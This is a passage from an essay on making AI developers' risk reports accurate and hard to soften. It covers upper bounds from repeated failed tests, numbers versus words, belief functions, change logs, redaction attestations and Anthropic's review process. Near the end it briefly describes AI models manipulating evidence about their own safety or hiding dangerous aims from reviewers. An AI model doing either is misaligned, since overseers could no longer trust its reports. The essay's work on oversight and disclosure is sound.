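Liability may make reports vaguer, because judges dismiss many claims about phrases like "we take safety seriously" as puffery, meaning talk too general for any sensible investor to rely on. A company that publishes a 2% estimate gives its opponents a specific claim to attack, which it could avoid by publishing "low". Piercey found that vague words already seem easier to justify, and liability gives assessors another reason to choose them. Lawyers may also advise staff not to write down their doubts, which would leave investigators without the drafts they need.

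Evidence from stock-market filings suggests the opposite. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard studied the risk warnings of American companies before and after the Securities and Exchange Commission made them compulsory in 2005. While the warnings were voluntary, companies more likely to be sued disclosed more risks, revised the text more from year to year and wrote more readably. Investors also learned more from these companies' warnings about how risky the companies were. After 2005, companies less likely to be sued caught up.

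However, being specific was the easiest way for those companies to protect themselves from lawsuits. A 1995 federal law shields companies from some lawsuits over their forecasts if they attach "meaningful cautionary statements", and boilerplate doesn't qualify. The law doesn't cover forecasts made in a company's first sale of shares to the public. AI risk reports have no similar protection, apart from the good-faith exception in SB 53. That exception ought to protect a developer that publishes a 2% estimate, shows how it reached the figure and turns out to be wrong. Until a court confirms this, a cautious lawyer will probably still prefer the word "low" to a number.

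Liability seems likely to make reports more accurate about things the law requires companies to state, such as test results, incidents and redactions, but vaguer about the overall verdict, which companies can word as they like. It does much less about what a company never finds out. California's SB 53 largely leaves developers to decide how rigorous their tests are and whether to use outside evaluators, so they can choose easy tests. The European code sets standards for rigor and normally requires independent outside evaluators.

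## How should a report be written so that softening is hard and visible?

Disclosure laws let developers word their own verdicts, so a lot depends on how they write their reports. A sentence can be accurate and still leave out most of what a reader needs.

### Twelve failed attempts

Suppose testers write "misuse risk is low" because a model failed all 12 attempts to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. If the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 12 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹². That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 22%, so the testers can be 95% confident only that the model succeeds less than 22% of the time. After 60 straight failures, that upper limit would be about 5%.

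If an assessor had thought every success rate equally likely before the test, their best estimate now would be about 7% (one in 14), not the bound. The bound still matters because attackers can try more than once.

| Test result | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 22% | 92% |
| 0 of 60 | 5% | 39% |
| 1 of 60 | 8% | 55% |
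| 0 of 300 | 1% | 10% |

Repeated attempts are less useful to a novice who can't tell which plan would work. The arithmetic also assumes that the attempts were independent. If the testers gave the model the same instructions 12 times, they learned mostly about those instructions.

The draft also jumps from one task to "misuse risk", which depends on how many people would try, what else they would need and how well the safeguards work. A better version would be:

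> The model failed all 12 attempts at the planning task. The best estimate of its success rate is 7% per attempt, but the result is consistent with rates up to 22% (95% upper bound). Confidence in the estimate is low because the testers used only one set of instructions and stopped each attempt after four hours. They did not test the model with its refusals removed, with specialist software or with a biologist's help, any of which could raise the rate. Four or more successes in 48 further attempts would raise the estimate, and 48 further failures would lower it to about 2%. The task is one step of an attack, so the result does not show how likely misuse is.

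Running 48 more attempts may cost very little if they are automated. If each attempt needs a human novice in a laboratory, the extra attempts could take months, and the developer may reasonably stop at 12 as long as it publishes the 22%.

### The case for and against numbers

Readers can't check how a developer combined its evidence if its report states likelihoods only in words. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that severe, unnoticed misalignment across a model's behavior was "very unlikely". It offered four arguments, two concluding that this was "unlikely" and two that it was "somewhat unlikely". If these phrases mean 15% and 30%, a reader who starts from even odds and treats the arguments as independent can multiply the odds (0.18 × 0.18 × 0.43 × 0.43) and get a probability of about 0.6%. If all four arguments rest on the same evidence, the reader has little reason to go below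 15%.

A developer can still describe risks in words and print a numerical range beside each term, as in "very low (0.1–1% a year)". In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, adding ranges doubled the share of readers who understood the terms as intended. The sentence must also name the specific event, since "serious harm" could mean almost anything.

A report should state its estimate and its confidence in that estimate in separate sentences. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of growing uncertainty, it could have reported whether its best estimate had changed and how much the range around that estimate had widened. METR separated such questions in its review of the February report by grading each major claim on its reasoning, how clearly Anthropic had explained the evidence, and whether METR agreed.

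The usual objection to numbers is false precision. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the risk of each, but as Jackson and colleagues point out, nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system used in open-ended settings. They describe an adaptation of the nuclear method that records assumptions and places risks in bands, which can be wide enough to avoid false precision. If assessors can't narrow a risk to within a factor of a thousand, they should say so rather than publish a single figure, which would stick in readers' minds.

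Lawyers may also prefer "low" to "22%" because a plaintiff could quote the number, but leaving out a figure the assessors knew also carries a legal risk.

A more radical objection is that probability is the wrong tool when ignorance matters more than chance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, so you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one of the six sides is certain to have a star, so your *Belief* in a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance.

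An expert can describe the risk of a catastrophe by dividing 100% between evidence that it will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn converts this to a probability by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence for and against. An expert who says "25%" might therefore mean 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance, or 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. A minister would want to know which, because the Plausibility of catastrophe (the evidence for it plus ignorance) is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

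Lohn also shows how to combine experts' judgments. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's weight is ignorance, the combined Belief in catastrophe is the chance that at least one has good evidence, 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%. The remaining 29% is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the other weights, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

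| What the experts' remaining 85% and 80% mean | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against, by Dempster's rule | 4% | 4% |
| Evidence against, by Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |

So the same two statements can support a Belief of 3% or 32%. Lohn calls the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results an important shortcoming, and notes that analysts have had more practice with probabilities. In a risk report, the method also has the problem that a developer could put the low Belief in its headline and a campaigner could quote the high Plausibility, and both would be using the method correctly.

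Lohn would keep asking for probabilities but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This seems the best use of his idea. The 12 failures are weak evidence against a capability, and a reader who sees that stated beside the 7% is less likely to mistake the 7% for a measurement.

### Deciding on the words before the results

Assessors who already know a test score can look for a verdict that makes it sound acceptable. They can prevent this by agreeing on the rules for the verdict before testing. For example, they might agree to write "below 5% per attempt" only after 60 failures and no successes, and to run more tests if any attempt succeeds.

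Anthropic has moved away from rules of this kind. In October 2024, according to its policy's changelog, it stopped using prespecified tests to decide whether a model had reached a threshold, because they might miss new dangers or be too strict, and asked for an overall argument instead. By February 2026, it acknowledged that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

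Fixed rules go out of date, sometimes within months. A developer that changes one could publish its verdict under both the old rule and the new. On 8 July 2026, a week before the date its August report covers, Anthropic revised its automation threshold to specify that a model doesn't cross it if AI is greatly speeding up research but other factors are slowing progress by as much. Anthropic gave a sensible reason, that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and published a marked-up copy of the policy. But readers can't tell from the marked-up copy whether the change affected the verdict, which a second verdict under the old definition would show.

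Staff surveys need the same care. After the February survey, in which the lowest answer was "<50% chance", METR recommended offering "<1% chance" or letting people write any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model and with what access. These changes would take each respondent a few minutes. The company should also decide in advance to follow up with every respondent or a random sample, so that it corrects mistaken reassurance as often as mistaken alarm. Even a good survey can't make staff better judges of a model. METR also suggested tracking other evidence, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research.

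### Dissent, drafts and redactions

Suppose 14 assessors put a risk at 1% and two put it at 20%. The median is 1% and the average is 3.4%, but a reader can't see from either figure that two informed people think the risk is 20 times as high as their colleagues do. The report could list all 16 estimates in one line, without names, and include a short explanation from the dissenters beside the verdict. Colleagues in a small team may still guess who the dissenters are, so some dissenters will need protection. Under Anthropic's policy, critics' comments go to the executives who approve the report, and later to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company isn't required to publish them.

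A change log would make softening visible. It would list every change to a probability, caveat or scope between the specialists' first full draft and the published text, with the reason for the change and the role of the person who asked for it. If four reviewers in turn trimmed an estimate, taking it from 20% to 10%, the log would show four reductions.

METR already does something similar. METR (2026) reviewed two dated versions of Anthropic's sabotage report and described in an appendix how its two reviews differed. Jurkovic and colleagues told readers that Anthropic's feedback had led only to minor changes, such as clearer wording. At the top of its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft and that METR approved the final text. This disclosure would have been better still with a list of the edits.

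The main drawback of a log is that a court could demand it. Staff who know this may settle the wording by phone before anyone writes a draft, and the log would then show no softening. A log also misses any sentence that a specialist left out because she expected an argument. It works best against small edits that each look harmless.

Redactions need a different safeguard, because the public can't compare the redacted report with the full one. Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose every redaction, and the company aims to give a brief reason for each. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic showed the redacted text to METR and an internal stress-testing team and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate. Anthropic could also sign a statement that nothing in the full version would make a reader estimate the risk as higher or be less confident in the verdict. METR made a comparable statement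 about its study of four companies, writing that, apart from noted exceptions, no further redacted information "was important to our conclusions".

Such a statement takes almost no effort to write and reveals no secrets. If Brinsa's account of the private August text is right, Anthropic could not honestly have signed it while telling the public that AI had "not yet" doubled the pace of its research. A false statement would also be easier to challenge under California's law than a vague word like "low".

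This safeguard will matter more as regulators receive fuller reports than the public does. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose a single format to satisfy the Californian, New York and European rules. Under their proposal, developers would send most indicators of insider threats to regulators in confidence. A single format saves developers work and makes their reports easier to compare, but someone still has to confirm that the public summary matches the confidential submission.

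### Anthropic's internal checks

Under Anthropic's policy, the two executives who approve a risk report also decide what to do with the models. If they want to release a model, they can avoid a hard decision by approving a milder assessment. If the specialists who draft the report signed the estimate and the executives signed only the decision, the executives could still release a model despite a 5% risk, but they would have to defend that choice. Specialists make mistakes too, so executives should be able to publish a disagreement beside the estimate but not change it.

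Anthropic shares the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees. If each had an independent 1% chance of noticing and reporting a misleading sentence, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would do so. But colleagues tend to share blind spots, so their chances wouldn't be fully independent. The policy also entitles them only to the final version, so they may not see what changed between drafts. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Until July 2026, the policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to the full text. They now receive a version with minimal redactions, because Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

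Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to require an external review of all or part of a risk report. The executives can't refuse, and the Trust must approve the reviewers. However, the review may be private, in which case the public learns nothing from it. Under the policy, reviewers who write publicly may publish anything except confidential information. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who expected different terms in future.

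Unless the Trust requests one, an outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automation threshold and the report's redactions prevent outsiders from judging its conclusions. The Trust, the board or either executive can declare that the redactions are that serious, but only Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, so its next report may be the first to require an outside review. The company could still argue that the announcement rested on future models, which the report might not cover.

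A compulsory review may also come too late to affect a release. Under the policy, the board and the Trust receive the report after the executives have approved it. Reviewers receive it within a week of that and are asked to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the misalignment assessment and included that review in the August report. A model can compare long drafts quickly and cheaply, so it would be useful for finding dropped caveats, but it is a poor final judge of whether models like itself are hiding dangerous aims. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem in its policy, warning that highly capable AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety.

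### Forecasts that outsiders can score

A report can include forecasts about the next few months, which readers can score, unlike a verdict that the risk of a catastrophe is "low". In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. It set a target date of 1 January 2027 and had "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October.

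That forecast had a date, a test and a recorded outcome, but no probability. Its Brier score was 0.16 if "moderate confidence" meant 60%, and 0.04 if it meant 80%. The company also judged its own success, and could make the forecast come true by working harder. Forecasts would be more informative if they covered things the company doesn't control, such as whether outside testers will find a general way around the biology classifiers within 90 days of a release.

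With 20 such forecasts in each report, readers would have 60 after three reports. Suppose the company gave each event a 20% chance, so that about 12 should happen. If 21 happened and the events were independent, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a calibrated forecaster would see a result that high less than one time in 100.

Companies could game the scores by choosing easy questions. A calibrated forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.0475 on events with a 95% chance of happening and 0.25 on coin-flips (lower is better). Outsiders should choose some of the questions and answer them too, so that readers can compare their scores with the company's. They should also judge the outcomes, because otherwise a company could protect its record by not looking very hard for a flaw. A bad record on small questions would be a strong reason to doubt the rest of the report, though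 a good one is only modest evidence that the company can forecast catastrophes.

### The price of candor

Suppose two developers have models that each succeed at a dangerous task 5% of the time. The first runs 12 attempts and has a 54% chance of seeing no successes, while the second runs 60 and has a less than 5% chance. If the first sees no successes and the second sees one, the second has stronger evidence that its model's success rate is low, because its results support an upper bound of 8% rather than 22%. But journalists may write that the second developer's model can help plan an attack, while the first may announce that its model failed every time.

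Some readers reward candor. Mowshowitz thought better of Anthropic for disclosing its mistakes, but he read all 186 pages of the August report, which few customers or investors will do.

Regulators, insurers and large customers could remove the advantage of testing less by using the upper bound whenever a developer gives no better-supported estimate. They would then assume a possible success rate of 22% for the developer with 12 failures and 8% for its more thorough competitor. A developer could lower its figure by running more tests, but not by softening its wording. The rule would be hard on small companies that can't afford many trials. It would also need a standard set of tasks, because developers would otherwise lower their figures by running 300 attempts at something their models were sure to fail. It can't be applied to judgments that don't come from repeated tests, such as whether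 a model has hidden aims.
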